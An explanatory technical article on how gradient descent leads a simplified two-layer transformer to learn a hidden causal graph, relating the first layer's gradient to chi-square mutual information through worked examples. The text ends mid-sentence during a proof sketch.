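# How gradient descent teaches attention to find each token's parent in a hidden causal graph

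## The task and the two-layer circuit that solves it

Present-day language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a sequence of symbols and predict what comes next. Their core operation, attention, moves information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones, and training determines which positions pass information to which. Researchers who examine trained networks often find attention patterns with an obvious use, such as a component that always draws on the symbol just before the current one. It is less obvious how training produces these patterns, because training only adjusts numbers to reduce prediction error.

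Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, studied the question in a setting where the experimenter knows the right pattern beforehand. In their prediction task, each symbol depends on at most one earlier symbol, its parent. The arrangement of parents is the same in every training sequence, but the input doesn't state it. They analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly shifting the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. They proved that this training leads the first attention layer to encode the arrangement of parents.

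### Tokens, attention and in-context learning

A transformer processes a sequence of symbols called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In this task, each token is one of S abstract values, and a sequence consists of T tokens, s_1 to s_T. The network represents each value as a one-hot vector, a list of S numbers with a 1 in the slot for that value and 0 everywhere else. It encodes positions separately.

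An attention head computes, for a position i, a score for every position j on which it may draw. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: the weight of j is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Scores of 0, 0 and 2 become weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and scores of 0, 0 and 10 put practically all the weight on the last position. The output of the head at i is the average of the vectors at the positions j, with these weights. Position i "attends to" position j when the weight is large. A causal mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, hence their weights to zero, so that a position can draw only on itself and on what came before it. If h is the matrix whose rows are the vectors at the T positions, and A is a matrix of trainable weights, the head computes

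attn(h; A) = softmax(mask(h A hᵀ)) h,

with the softmax applied row by row. Ordinary transformers build A as the product of a "query" and a "key" matrix and multiply the result by a "value" matrix. They also alternate attention with small feed-forward networks (MLPs) that work on each position separately. The theory leaves those out.

In-context learning is a network's ability to adapt its predictions to patterns in the current input without changing its weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) traced this ability in small attention-only models to a circuit they named the induction head. It looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, so after a sequence such as A, B, …, A, it raises the probability of B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe the mechanism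 as two heads in different layers. The head in the lower layer copies each token's predecessor into that token's representation. The head in the upper layer compares the current token, A, with these copied predecessors and attends to tokens whose predecessor was also A, such as the B in this example. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised common word pairs would not help.

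The circuit needs two layers because the attention score between two positions in the first layer depends only on the tokens at those positions and on where they are. The score can't reflect whether a candidate's *predecessor* was an A until an earlier layer has copied the predecessor's token to the candidate's position. This doesn't rule out a different one-layer solution, but *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that it would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer solution needs to be. That proof covers exact copying of the token that followed the previous occurrence. For the averaging version discussed below, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reports that two layers with one head each are enough, while one layer with one head needs an exponentially larger hidden dimension.

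### A fixed graph and a fresh kernel

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each value depends only on the one before it. The transition kernel π is a table giving the probability π(s′ | s) that s′ follows s. The stationary distribution μ is the distribution over values that π leaves unchanged, and it gives the share of time the chain spends at each value in the long run. For example, suppose there are two values, a and b, where a is followed by a with probability 0.9 and b is followed by a with probability 0.3. Then μ(a) = 0.75, since one more step gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Nichani and colleagues assume that the kernel is irreducible (every value can eventually lead to every other) and aperiodic (the possible return times to a value are not all multiples of some number greater than 1). Such a kernel has exactly one μ, and the chain's distribution converges to it from any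 starting value.

In their task the dependence runs along the arrows of a graph, and the order of the sequence matters only in that arrows point forward. Before training begins, the experimenter fixes a set of arrows between the positions 1 to T, each from an earlier position to a later one, with at most one arrow arriving at any position. This is the latent causal graph. The position at the other end of the arrow into i is the parent of i, written p(i), and a position without a parent is a root. Every training sequence then comes from the same recipe:

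1. Draw a new kernel π from a prior, that is, a probability distribution over kernels.
2. Go through positions 1 to T − 1 in order. At a root, draw the token from μ. At any other position i, draw it from π(· | s_p(i)), the row of the kernel that belongs to the parent's value.
3. Draw the last input token, s_T, uniformly from the S values, regardless of everything before it.
4. Draw the target, s_{T+1}, from π(· | s_T).

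The network receives s_1 to s_T and must output a probability for each possible value of the target. It cannot predict the target with certainty, even with the exact kernel, because the target is drawn at random.

All arrows in a sequence share one kernel, so observations from different positions can be pooled. Because roots are drawn from μ and the kernel leaves μ unchanged, every token before the last has distribution μ given the kernel, whatever the graph. The graph can therefore be inferred only from how pairs of tokens vary together, not from how often each value appears at each position. The last token is a query about what the kernel produces after that value. Because this token is drawn uniformly, all S possible queries are equally frequent, and position T is a root.

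Two graphs serve as the standard cases. In the chain, the parent of each position is the one before it, p(i) = i − 1, and the tokens up to T − 1 form an ordinary Markov chain. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this case on its own in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, mainly with two or three token values. They drew each row of the kernel from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes all lists of probabilities equally likely. Their transformers learned a circuit they call a *statistical* induction head, which weights each token in proportion to how often it followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

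The other standard graph consists of input-output pairs. Odd positions are roots and hold inputs x. Each even position holds the corresponding output f(x), and its parent is the position before it, so p(2k) = 2k − 1. A prompt that gives several examples of an unknown function and then a new input has this format. Nichani and colleagues present the graph with a deterministic function, for which π(s′ | s) is 1 if s′ = f(s) and 0 otherwise. Strictly speaking, this kernel violates their own conditions, because a deterministic rule on more than one value either cannot reach some values from others or cycles through them in a fixed order. Their experiments on this graph avoid the problem by drawing the rows of π at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so that an input makes some outputs more likely but does not determine the output.

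### What goes into the weights and what comes from the context

All sequences share the same graph, but each has a new kernel. A single short sequence provides little information about the graph when the kernel is also unknown. Across many sequences, however, the same pairs of positions are related, and the network can store this pattern in its weights. The current sequence's kernel has most likely never occurred before, so the network can estimate it only from the tokens in that sequence.

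In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on the chain graph with ten values, but drew all training sequences from a fixed stock of K kernels instead of using fresh ones. When K was small, the network memorised the stock. It used the context only to identify which kernel had produced the sequence, retrieved that kernel's probabilities from its weights, and failed on kernels outside the stock. Above a threshold in K, it switched abruptly to estimating the kernel from the context, which also works for unseen kernels. For K in a range above that threshold, the network drifted back to memorising with longer training.

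In both the generalising solution and the final form of the memorising one, the first attention layer attends to the previous token, because both need to register which value followed which. In the second layer, the memorising network spreads its attention widely, while the generalising network attends to the positions that followed earlier occurrences of the current value. A fixed graph by itself therefore favours attending to parents, but it takes a supply of new kernels to push the network to estimate the kernel in context. Nichani and colleagues draw a new kernel for every sequence, so the network can't rely on a memorised set.

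### A transformer with separate compartments

In an ordinary transformer, each position carries one vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues compare the stream to a communication channel because an attention head reads from it at one position and writes to it at another. The layers' contributions can overlap in the sum, which makes it hard to tell where each part of the vector came from.

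Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided this by having each layer append its output to the token's vector and leave the existing entries unchanged. This was one of several constraints that let them convert the trained transformers into readable computer programs. Nichani and colleagues use the same idea in what they call the disentangled transformer. Each vector starts as a one-hot code of the token, with S entries, joined to a one-hot code of its position, with T entries. A layer with a single head appends an output as long as the existing vector, so the length grows from S + T to 2(S + T) after one layer and 4(S + T) after two. The model has no MLPs. One attention matrix A replaces the query and key matrices, and the final output matrix absorbs the value matrices.

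A disentangled transformer computes the same functions as an ordinary attention-only transformer with the same depth and number of heads. It is an ordinary transformer whose residual stream is wide enough to give each output its own block, since adding an output to an empty block is the same as appending it. Conversely, take any ordinary attention-only transformer with token embeddings E and position embeddings P. Its starting vector at each position is the sum of a column of E and a column of P, which equals Z = [E P] times the disentangled record. The attention scores depend on the starting vectors only through the query matrix Q and the key matrix K, so setting A = Zᵀ Q Kᵀ Z reproduces them exactly. After the first layer, Z gains an extra block VZ, where V is the value matrix, and the same argument applies to each later layer. At the end, the output matrix absorbs the last Z.

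*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests picturing the disentangled stream as an ordinary one of very large dimension, in which all the activations are almost orthogonal and so hardly interfere. The equivalence between the two architectures concerns only which functions they can express. Gradient descent on A takes a different path from gradient descent on Q and K separately, so a theorem about training one form does not automatically apply to the other.

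### The circuit on a small example

The circuit that solves the task generalises the induction head, which looks up what came after earlier occurrences of the current token. This circuit instead looks up what descended from those occurrences. Nichani and colleagues illustrate it on a graph with five generated positions and a final query position, so T = 6. Position 1 is a root with two children, positions 2 and 3. Position 4 is a child of 2, and position 5 is a child of 3. With three values a, b and c, one possible sequence is:

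| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | a | c | b | a |
| Parent's position | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none |
| Parent's value | – | a | a | b | a | – |
| Parent's value equals the last token? | – | yes | yes | no | yes | – |

The first layer fills in the row of parents' values. Its attention scores depend only on positions, not on tokens. The pair (i, j) has score β₁ if j is the parent of i, and 0 otherwise. With i positions to choose from, the softmax puts weight exp(β₁) / (exp(β₁) + i − 1) on the parent, which approaches one as β₁ grows. Position 5 thus attends to its parent, position 3, in the opposite direction to the graph's arrow, and appends the a there to its own record.

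The second layer compares the last token with these appended values. Position i gets the score β₂ if its parent's value equals s_T, and 0 otherwise. For large β₂, the last position spreads its attention evenly over the matching positions, here 2, 3 and 5, and averages their tokens, b, a and b. The output layer outputs this average as the prediction, which assigns probability 1/3 to a, 2/3 to b and 0 to c.

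The circuit has counted. In general it outputs the empirical transition frequencies

π̂(s′ | s) = (number of arrows j → i with s_j = s and s_i = s′) / (number of arrows j → i with s_j = s),

evaluated at s = s_T. On the chain graph this is the share of earlier occurrences of the current token that s′ followed, which is just what a statistical induction head computes. On the pair graph it is the share of the examples with input s_T whose output was s′. As the number of arrows that start from the value s grows, the frequencies approach the true row of the kernel.

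A root has no parent to attend to, so all its first-layer scores are 0 and it attends equally to itself and everything before it, appending the average of their values. The published example leaves the two roots blank, but applying the formulas to this sequence fills them in and changes the prediction. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so it appends its own value, a. This matches the last token, so position 1 joins positions 2, 3 and 5 in the average, and the prediction becomes one half a and one half b. Position 6 appends an average in which a has weight one half. Its score is therefore β₂/2, and its weight relative to the true matches vanishes as β₂ grows. Nichani and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote to a related construction, noting that such early roots make up a vanishing fraction of a typical sequence. That is right for long sequences, where one extra position among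 several hundred hardly changes the average, unlike one among four here.

The formula is undefined when no position has a parent with the last token's value. If the last token were c, for example, the formula would give 0/0, but the circuit would still make a prediction. The blend at position 6 would be the only record containing any trace of c, so for large β₂ the last position would attend to itself and predict c with certainty, without justification.

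### Counting and better than counting

Even when the circuit counts correctly, raw frequencies are not the best possible forecast from a short sequence. In the example, the kernel's row for a is estimated from only three observations, which is too few to justify giving c zero probability. Longer sequences can have the same problem. Nichani and colleagues use S = 10 and T = 20 in their single-parent experiments, so the pair graph has at most ten arrows for the kernel's ten rows, or about one observation per row.

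For the chain graph, Edelman and colleagues give the Bayesian estimate under their uniform prior, which adds one to each count before dividing. Applied to the example, this rule turns the counts 1, 2 and 0 into 2, 3 and 1, and the forecast becomes 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. This ignores the small amount of information about the kernel in the root's own value, as Edelman and colleagues also do for the first token of the chain. The two estimates converge as the counts grow.

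Part of the gap closes without any change of architecture, because the circuit computes plain counts only when β₂ is infinite, and trained weights are finite. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) derives what such circuits compute at finite scale, for chains in which the next token may depend on several preceding ones. When it depends on only one, a matching position gets weight exp(β₂) and a non-matching position still gets weight 1, so the output mixes the frequencies after the current value with the overall frequencies in the sequence. With β₂ = 2, and ignoring the roots, the small example gives c a probability of about 0.04 instead of 0. The paper also shows that a special token at the beginning of the sequence, which many language models already have, can serve the same purpose as the Bayesian's added counts, because it gives the last position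 something constant to attend to. The network in the theorem of Nichani and colleagues has no such token. Its target is the plain frequency table, which is a good answer because the sequence is long.

### The reduced model

Very few of the weights in the full two-layer model take part in the circuit. The first attention matrix has blocks that compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions and positions with positions, and only the last of these does anything. In the second attention matrix the one active block compares the token at the last position with the token that the first layer appended elsewhere. The output matrix merely reads off one compartment. Trained networks turn out to have nearly the same pattern of zeros, and Nichani and colleagues therefore fix the pattern in advance and train only the two blocks that matter: a T × T matrix A⁽¹⁾ over positions and an S × S matrix A⁽²⁾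 over values. The result is the reduced model, on which their main theorem rests. If X is the T × S matrix whose rows are the one-hot codes of the tokens, and x_T is the code of the last token, the prediction is

f(s_1, …, s_T) = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(mask(A⁽¹⁾)) X A⁽²⁾ᵀ x_T ).

The inner softmax turns each row of A⁽¹⁾ into attention weights over the positions up to and including i. Multiplying by X gives, for each position, the average of the tokens it attends to, which is ideally the value of its parent. The product with A⁽²⁾ᵀ x_T scores how well that value fits the last token, the outer softmax turns the T scores into weights, and the final Xᵀ adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same value. The result is already a list of S probabilities. A value absent from the sequence always gets probability zero, so the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability,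 would be infinite whenever that value was the target. Nichani and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant inside the logarithm.

The circuit of the previous paragraphs is the special case in which A⁽¹⁾ is β₁ times the table of parents, with a 1 at (i, p(i)) and 0 elsewhere, and A⁽²⁾ is β₂ times the identity matrix. At the sizes used in the experiments, S = 10 and T = 20, the full disentangled model has 5,700 weights. The reduced model has 310: 100 in A⁽²⁾ and the 210 entries of A⁽¹⁾ that the causal mask does not exclude.

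Edelman and colleagues similarly reduce the model for the chain problem to one component for positions and one for values. Their model has no softmax, and its positional component has a single number for each distance, so one setting makes every position attend to the token before it. This needs few parameters and works for a chain, but not for an irregular graph, where the distance from a token to its parent varies. The reduced model for causal graphs instead has a separate entry in A⁽¹⁾ for every pair of positions, and its architecture doesn't favour the previous token or any other candidate. The first layer's attention pattern is also the same for every input sequence, so anything A⁽¹⁾ encodes about the graph must come from the gradient.

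## What the gradient of the first attention layer measures

The reduced model starts training from A⁽¹⁾ = 0, where every position attends equally to itself and to everything before it. A gradient step then raises or lowers the entry for each pair of positions (i, j), depending on whether the loss would fall or rise if i attended slightly more to j. Nichani and colleagues calculated this effect on the loss for every pair. When j is the parent of i, it depends on the χ²-mutual information of the two tokens, a measure of how strongly they depend on each other. For every other j, it depends on a different quantity, which can be zero or negative when the two tokens are strongly dependent.

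### Measuring dependence between two tokens

Two random variables are independent when their joint distribution, the table of probabilities for every pair of values, equals the product of their separate distributions, the marginals. A measure of dependence therefore needs a way to express how far one distribution lies from another. An f-divergence does this with a convex function f for which f(1) = 0. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

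D_f(P‖Q) = Σ_x Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)).

If P and Q are the same, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Convexity ensures that it is never negative. The choice f(z) = z log z gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of classical information theory. The choice f(z) = (z − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ_x (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x) = Σ_x P(x)²/Q(x) − 1.

The f-mutual information I_f(Y; Z) of two variables is the f-divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this is the ordinary mutual information. With the chi-square divergence, it is the χ²-mutual information:

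I_χ²(Y; Z) = Σ_{y,z} P(y, z)² / (P(y) P(z)) − 1.

If two fair coins land on the same side with probability 0.9, the two matching outcomes have probability 0.45 each and the two mixed ones 0.05 each. If the coins were independent, all four outcomes would have probability 0.25. The χ²-mutual information of the coins is therefore (2 × 0.45² + 2 × 0.05²)/0.25 − 1 = 0.64, while their ordinary mutual information is 0.53 bits. Both measures are zero for independent coins. For variables with S possible values, the χ²-mutual information can reach S − 1 when each variable determines the other.

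In the prediction task, the kernel π changes from sequence to sequence, so the relevant measure is the conditional version, I_χ²(Y; Z | π). This measure averages the information computed separately for each kernel. Merging all sequences into one joint distribution before measuring dependence gives a different number, which is sometimes badly misleading.

### The prediction when the second layer has little effect

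Nichani and colleagues start with a second-layer matrix A⁽²⁾ equal to β₀ times the identity, where β₀ is a small positive number, and leave it there while the first layer trains. Write w(i, j) for the weight with which position i attends to position j in the first layer, and z_i for the total weight that i gives to positions holding the same value as the last token:

z_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} w(i, j) · 1(s_j = s_T).

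Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The second layer gives position i the score β₀z_i. When β₀ is close to zero the scores are nearly equal, and a first-order expansion of the outer softmax gives

softmax(β₀z)_i ≈ 1/T + (β₀/T)(z_i − z̄),

where z̄ is the mean of the z_i. If μ̂(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the sequence, adding these weights over the positions that hold s′ gives the prediction

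f(s′) ≈ μ̂(s′) + (β₀/T) Σ_i (1(s_i = s′) − μ̂(s′)) z_i.

The first term does not depend on the last token. The second term is a small correction, equal to β₀ times the covariance, across positions, between holding the value s′ and attending to copies of the last token. The first layer contributes to the prediction only through this correction.

In the six-token example a, b, a, c, b, a, the frequencies of a, b and c are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Position 5 holds b, and its parent, position 3, holds a, which is also the last token. At the start, position 5 attends equally to the first five positions, two of which hold a, so z_5 = 0.4. If it attended only to position 3, z_5 would be 1, and the predicted probability of b would rise by (β₀/6) × (2/3) × 0.6, or about 0.067β₀. This would lower the loss if the target is b. But attending only to position 1, which also holds a, would have the same effect,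 so one sequence is not enough to distinguish the parent from another position that holds the same value. The difference appears only in an average over many sequences, such as the population gradient, which averages over infinitely many.

The starting value β₀ must be positive. If it were zero, the first layer would not affect the prediction and its gradient would vanish. The same happens if all entries of A⁽²⁾ are equal. A negative β₀ would reverse the gradient and drive attention away from the parent. The theorem therefore assumes that the second layer already favours matching values at least slightly.

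Some evidence suggests that ordinary training supplies this itself. Edelman and colleagues analyzed their simplified model of the chain task with two token values and constant starting weights in both components. The first gradient step raises the diagonal entries of the second-layer matrix about four times as much as the others. The positional component gets no useful information about the previous token from this step, and gives that token the largest weight only after the second step. Their trained transformers also spent a long plateau predicting roughly from the token frequencies in the sequence, as the first term above does, before they abruptly learned the transitions.

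### From the loss to the parent score

The model predicts s′ with a probability close to μ̂(s′). The logarithm in the loss has slope 1/μ̂(s′) there, so the same increase in predicted probability reduces the loss more for a rare target than for a common one. The small constant inside the logarithm changes this only slightly. The last token takes each value s with probability 1/S, and the target is then s′ with probability π(s′ | s). If the token at j has the value s, increasing the weight w(i, j) raises z_i, which changes f(s′) by (β₀/T)(1(s_i = s′) − μ̂(s′)) per unit of z_i.

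Multiplying these factors and averaging shows that each unit of weight w(i, j) lowers the loss by β₀/(ST) times

ĝ(i, j) = E[ Σ_{s,s′} (π(s′ | s)/μ̂(s′)) · (1(s_i = s′) − μ̂(s′)) · 1(s_j = s) ].

In the part with −μ̂(s′), the frequency cancels against the denominator. What remains sums to exactly −1, because the probabilities π(s′ | s) sum to one over s′ and the token at j has exactly one value. In a long sequence, the frequencies μ̂ also settle near the stationary distribution μ of that sequence's kernel. Putting μ in place of μ̂ gives the parent score:

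g(i, j) = E_π[ Σ_{s,s′} (π(s′ | s)/μ(s′)) · P(s_j = s, s_i = s′ | π) ] − 1.

To first order in β₀, the loss is therefore a constant minus β₀/(ST) times the sum of w(i, j) g(i, j) over all pairs of positions. The score g(i, j) measures how much attention from i to j reduces the loss.

Gradient descent does not set the weights w(i, j) directly. It changes the entries of A⁽¹⁾, and raising one entry lowers the weights of all the others in its row. The Jacobian of the softmax, the matrix of its partial derivatives, describes this trade-off. It has w(i, j)(1 − w(i, j)) on the diagonal and −w(i, j) w(i, k) elsewhere. Multiplying the scores by this matrix gives the direction in which gradient descent moves each entry:

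−∂L/∂A⁽¹⁾(i, j) ≈ (β₀/(ST)) · w(i, j) · ( g(i, j) − Σ_k w(i, k) g(i, k) ).

An entry grows if its score is above the attention-weighted average score in its row and shrinks if it is below. Adding the same constant to every score in a row changes nothing, so the −1 in the definition of g doesn't affect training. It only sets the score of independent tokens to zero. All attention weights in row i start at 1/i, so the first step ranks the candidates exactly by their scores. The rows don't affect one another in this approximation.

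Nichani and colleagues show that linearising the softmax and replacing frequencies by μ each introduce an error of at most order 1/√T_eff, in units of g. The effective sequence length T_eff is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any tree of the graph, so for a chain it equals T. The bound on the softmax error requires β₀ to be at most of order T_eff^(−3/2). This is very small because the proof sets the constant inside the logarithm to T_eff^(−1/2), and the error bound grows with β₀ divided by the square of that constant. The experiments use T = 20, for which 1/√T is already 0.22 before multiplying by the proof's unspecified constants. The guarantee therefore applies to much longer sequences than the ones on which the method works in the experiments.

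### Matching the query and its answer

The formula for g has a more concrete reading. The factor π(s′ | s) entered it as the probability that the target, y = s_{T+1}, has the value s′ when the last token has the value s. Given the kernel, this last pair of tokens is independent of the earlier ones, so the sum over s and s′ is an average over real queries and answers. For positions j ≤ i < T, it follows that

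g(i, j) = S · E[ 1(s_j = s_T and s_i = y) / μ(y) ] − 1.

The score thus measures how often the tokens at j and i repeat the query and its answer, compared with chance. If the tokens at j and i were independent draws from μ, the token at j would equal the query with probability 1/S, and the token at i would equal the answer with probability μ(y), which cancels against the denominator. The expectation would then be 1/S and the score would be 0. A score of 0.64 means that matches, weighted by 1/μ(y), are 64% more common than they would be under independence.

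The two conditions in the match follow from how the circuit works. When the first layer attends from i to j and s_j equals the last token, the second layer attends more to position i. This lowers the loss only if the token at i is the answer.

This reading also explains how one gradient, averaged over many kernels, can detect a dependence that differs from kernel to kernel. In each sequence, the same kernel governs the parent-child pair and the query-answer pair. If a usually leads to b in one sequence, it does so for both pairs. In another sequence a may usually lead to c, but the two pairs still tend to match, so the matches add up across sequences. If i is a root or j belongs to a different tree, the two tokens are independent given the kernel, and the score is exactly zero.

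In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) drop the uniform draw of the last token and allow several parents. A modified χ²-mutual information determines which parents their network selects. With one parent, their theory recovers the result of Nichani and colleagues.

### Why the score is mutual information only at the parent

If j is the parent of i, the probability of finding s at j and s′ at i is μ(s)π(s′ | s). The kernel then appears twice in the formula for g, once through the target and once through the pair in the context, and the score becomes

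g(i, p(i)) = E_π[ Σ_{s,s′} μ(s) π(s′ | s)² / μ(s′) ] − 1 = I_χ²(s_i; s_p(i) | π).

The second equality applies the definition of χ²-mutual information to this joint distribution, whose marginals are both μ. The square arises because the same table occurs in two roles, and the denominator comes from the slope of the logarithm. The training objective is the ordinary loss for predicting a token and does not include this measure. By contrast, the later paper *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a training objective built on a mutual information from the f-divergence family.

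Nichani and colleagues summarise their finding as a gradient that computes the χ²-mutual information between pairs of tokens. Their formulas support this as an exact statement for a token and its parent only. To see what the gradient measures elsewhere, consider how much more probable each pair of values is than it would be under independence. Along a single arrow of the graph, the relative excess is

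u(s, s′) = π(s′ | s)/μ(s′) − 1.

For the tokens at two arbitrary positions j and i, it is

v(s, s′) = P(s_j = s, s_i = s′ | π)/(μ(s) μ(s′)) − 1.

For a given kernel, the χ²-mutual information of the two tokens is Σ μ(s)μ(s′) v(s, s′)², and their contribution to the parent score is Σ μ(s)μ(s′) u(s, s′) v(s, s′). Both u and v average to zero under the weights μ(s)μ(s′), so the information is a variance and the score is a covariance. The information measures the strength of any form of dependence, while the score measures how closely the dependence resembles that of a single arrow. At the parent, u and v are the same table, so the two quantities are equal.

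The score and the information differ clearly when the kernel runs in a circle. Let a lead to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 14/15, and let each of the two other transitions out of a value have probability 1/30. On the chain graph, the parent's score and information are both 1.62. The grandparent still predicts the token well, with a χ²-mutual information of 1.31 out of a possible 2, but its score is −0.73. When the query is a, the answer is usually b, whereas a token whose grandparent is a is usually c. Attention to the grandparent would therefore make the second layer add weight to wrong answers, and the gradient reduces it. Four arrows back, the information has fallen to 0.86, but the score is 1.18, because four steps around a circle of three end in the same place as one.

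### A chain that either repeats or alternates

The difference also matters when the kernel varies. An example is the chain graph with two values and a kernel that repeats the previous value with probability (1 + λ)/2 and otherwise switches. Here λ is the second eigenvalue of the kernel's table (the first is always 1), and μ gives each value probability 1/2. Two tokens d arrows apart are equal with probability (1 + λ^d)/2. Each sequence has λ = 0.8 or λ = −0.8 with equal probability, so half of the sequences mostly repeat and half mostly alternate. This prior satisfies the conditions of the theorem.

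The matching formula gives the scores. Suppose the token at j equals the query. The token at i is d arrows away from this shared value and the answer is one arrow away from it, so the token at i and the answer agree with probability (1 + λ^(d+1))/2, as if d + 1 arrows separated them. Since S = 2 and μ(y) = 1/2, the score for a fixed λ is λ^(d+1), and g is the mean of λ^(d+1) over the two kinds of sequence.

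| Position attended to | d | Score, λ = 0.8 | Score, λ = −0.8 | Parent score g | χ²-information within sequences | χ²-information after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Grandparent | 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Great-grandparent | 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0 |

The parent has the highest score. The grandparent's score is zero, although the token depends on its grandparent in every sequence. A token usually equals its grandparent in both kinds of sequence, since two repetitions and two switches both lead back to the same value. This matches the relation between the query and the answer when the sequence repeats and is the opposite of it when the sequence alternates, so the two effects cancel. The great-grandparent has a score of 0.41, larger than its χ²-information of 0.26, because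 three repetitions lead to the same value as one, and three switches lead to the same value as one.

The row for j = i shows another difference from a search by mutual information. Every token is maximally dependent on itself, so that search needs a rule to exclude j = i. Here, no such rule is necessary because the score is zero, even though the causal mask lets a position attend to itself.

The last column of the table shows the dependence measured after merging all sequences. In the merged data, a child repeats its parent half the time and differs from it half the time, so the two look independent. The same happens with the great-grandparent. Of the earlier positions in the table, only the grandparent still looks informative, so a procedure that chose the strongest pooled dependence would pick it instead of the parent. This failure is general because the theorem assumes that all transition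 probabilities average 1/S over the prior, so whenever every kernel has a uniform μ, pooling completely removes the dependence between parent and child.

Pooling can also create dependence where no arrow exists. Suppose μ(a) = 0.75 in half of the sequences and 0.25 in the other half. Two tokens from separate trees are independent within each sequence. In the merged data, both are a with probability (0.75² + 0.25²)/2, about 0.31 instead of 0.25, because a sequence with an a at one position is more likely to be one in which a is common. The pooled χ²-information is about 0.06, while the parent score is zero. The gradient avoids both mistakes because, within each sequence, it multiplies the dependence in the context by the dependence between query and answer before averaging over sequences.

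The gradient also increases attention to some wrong positions. At position 4 of the repeating-or-alternating chain, the four candidates start with equal attention and have an average score of 0.26. The first step changes each candidate's entry in proportion to its score minus this average, which is +0.38 for the parent, +0.15 for the great-grandparent, and −0.26 for both the grandparent and the position itself. The parent gains the most, but further steps are needed to remove the great-grandparent's share.

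Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern independently. For symmetric two-state chains, once the second layer favours matching values, the part of their model's gradient that varies with distance d is proportional to the mean of λ^(d+1), multiplied by a factor that declines with d. They draw the probability of repeating from an interval centred on 1/2, so positive and negative λ are equally likely and the mean is zero at every even d. Their model has no softmax, and they train it with a margin loss, which penalises a wrong value whose score comes too close to the right one's. The pattern therefore does not depend on the softmax or the logarithmic loss. They also saw it while training transformers. Shortly before the induction head formed, the positional weights began to favour looking back an odd number of tokens, although only the previous token was useful.

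## Why the parent gets the largest score, and when it does not

In the chain that repeats or alternates, the parent has the highest score, 0.64, and the great-grandparent is second with 0.41. Nichani and colleagues prove that the parent comes first in any graph with at most one arrow into each position, if the prior over kernels meets certain conditions. They first show that the parent has more mutual information with the token than any other earlier position does, and then that it also has the highest score among them. A position's attention to itself needs a separate argument, and the result fails most easily in that case.

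### From mutual information to the score

Suppose that a variable W affects Z only through Y, so that anyone who has Y gains nothing from W when predicting Z. By the data processing inequality, W then has at most as much mutual information with Z as Y has:

I_f(W; Z) ≤ I_f(Y; Z).

This holds for mutual information defined with any f-divergence. A copy of a noisy copy contains no more information about the original than the first copy does.

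In the causal graph, the parent takes the role of Y. Fix a kernel and take any position j before i in the same tree. Arrows only point forward, so j cannot be a descendant of i, and the path from j to i must end with the arrow from p(i) to i. Given the parent's value, the token at i is a fresh draw from one row of the kernel, and s_j makes no difference to it. Therefore

I_f(s_i; s_j | π) ≤ I_f(s_i; s_p(i) | π).

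The argument covers grandparents, siblings and more distant relatives. Positions in other trees have no information about s_i. However, the argument requires a known kernel. If the kernel is unknown, every token gives some information about it, so a distant token can help to predict s_i even when the parent is known.

The score is not itself a mutual information except at the parent, so this ranking does not settle the matter. In the notation of the previous section, the score is the covariance of u, the relative excess along a single arrow, and v, the relative excess for the tokens at j and i. Any two numbers satisfy uv ≤ (u² + v²)/2. Averaging both sides gives

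g(i, j) ≤ ½ I_χ²(s_i; s_p(i) | π) + ½ I_χ²(s_i; s_j | π).

The second information is no larger than the first, so the right-hand side is at most I_χ²(s_i; s_p(i) | π), which is the parent's score. In the repeating-or-alternating chain, the right-hand side is 0.45 for the great-grandparent, close to its actual score of 0.41. For the grandparent, the right-hand side is 0.52, but the actual score is 0.

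### Ruling out a tie

The inequality still allows another position to tie with the parent. Ruling out a tie requires each extra arrow to destroy some information. A contraction coefficient is the largest fraction of a divergence that can remain after a random step, so a coefficient below 1 means that some is always lost. For the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, the coefficient is the largest such distance between any two rows of the kernel. This number, α, is called Dobrushin's coefficient. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) recounts that α is also an upper bound on the contraction coefficient of every other f-divergence, including the chi-square divergence.

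Nichani and colleagues apply this along the path between i and j. Let k be their closest common ancestor, which is j itself if j is an ancestor of i. Each arrow from k down to j multiplies the χ²-information by at most α. Because mutual information is symmetric, the same reasoning works on the other branch, from k down to i, where all arrows but one contribute a factor. If the whole path has d arrows, the result is

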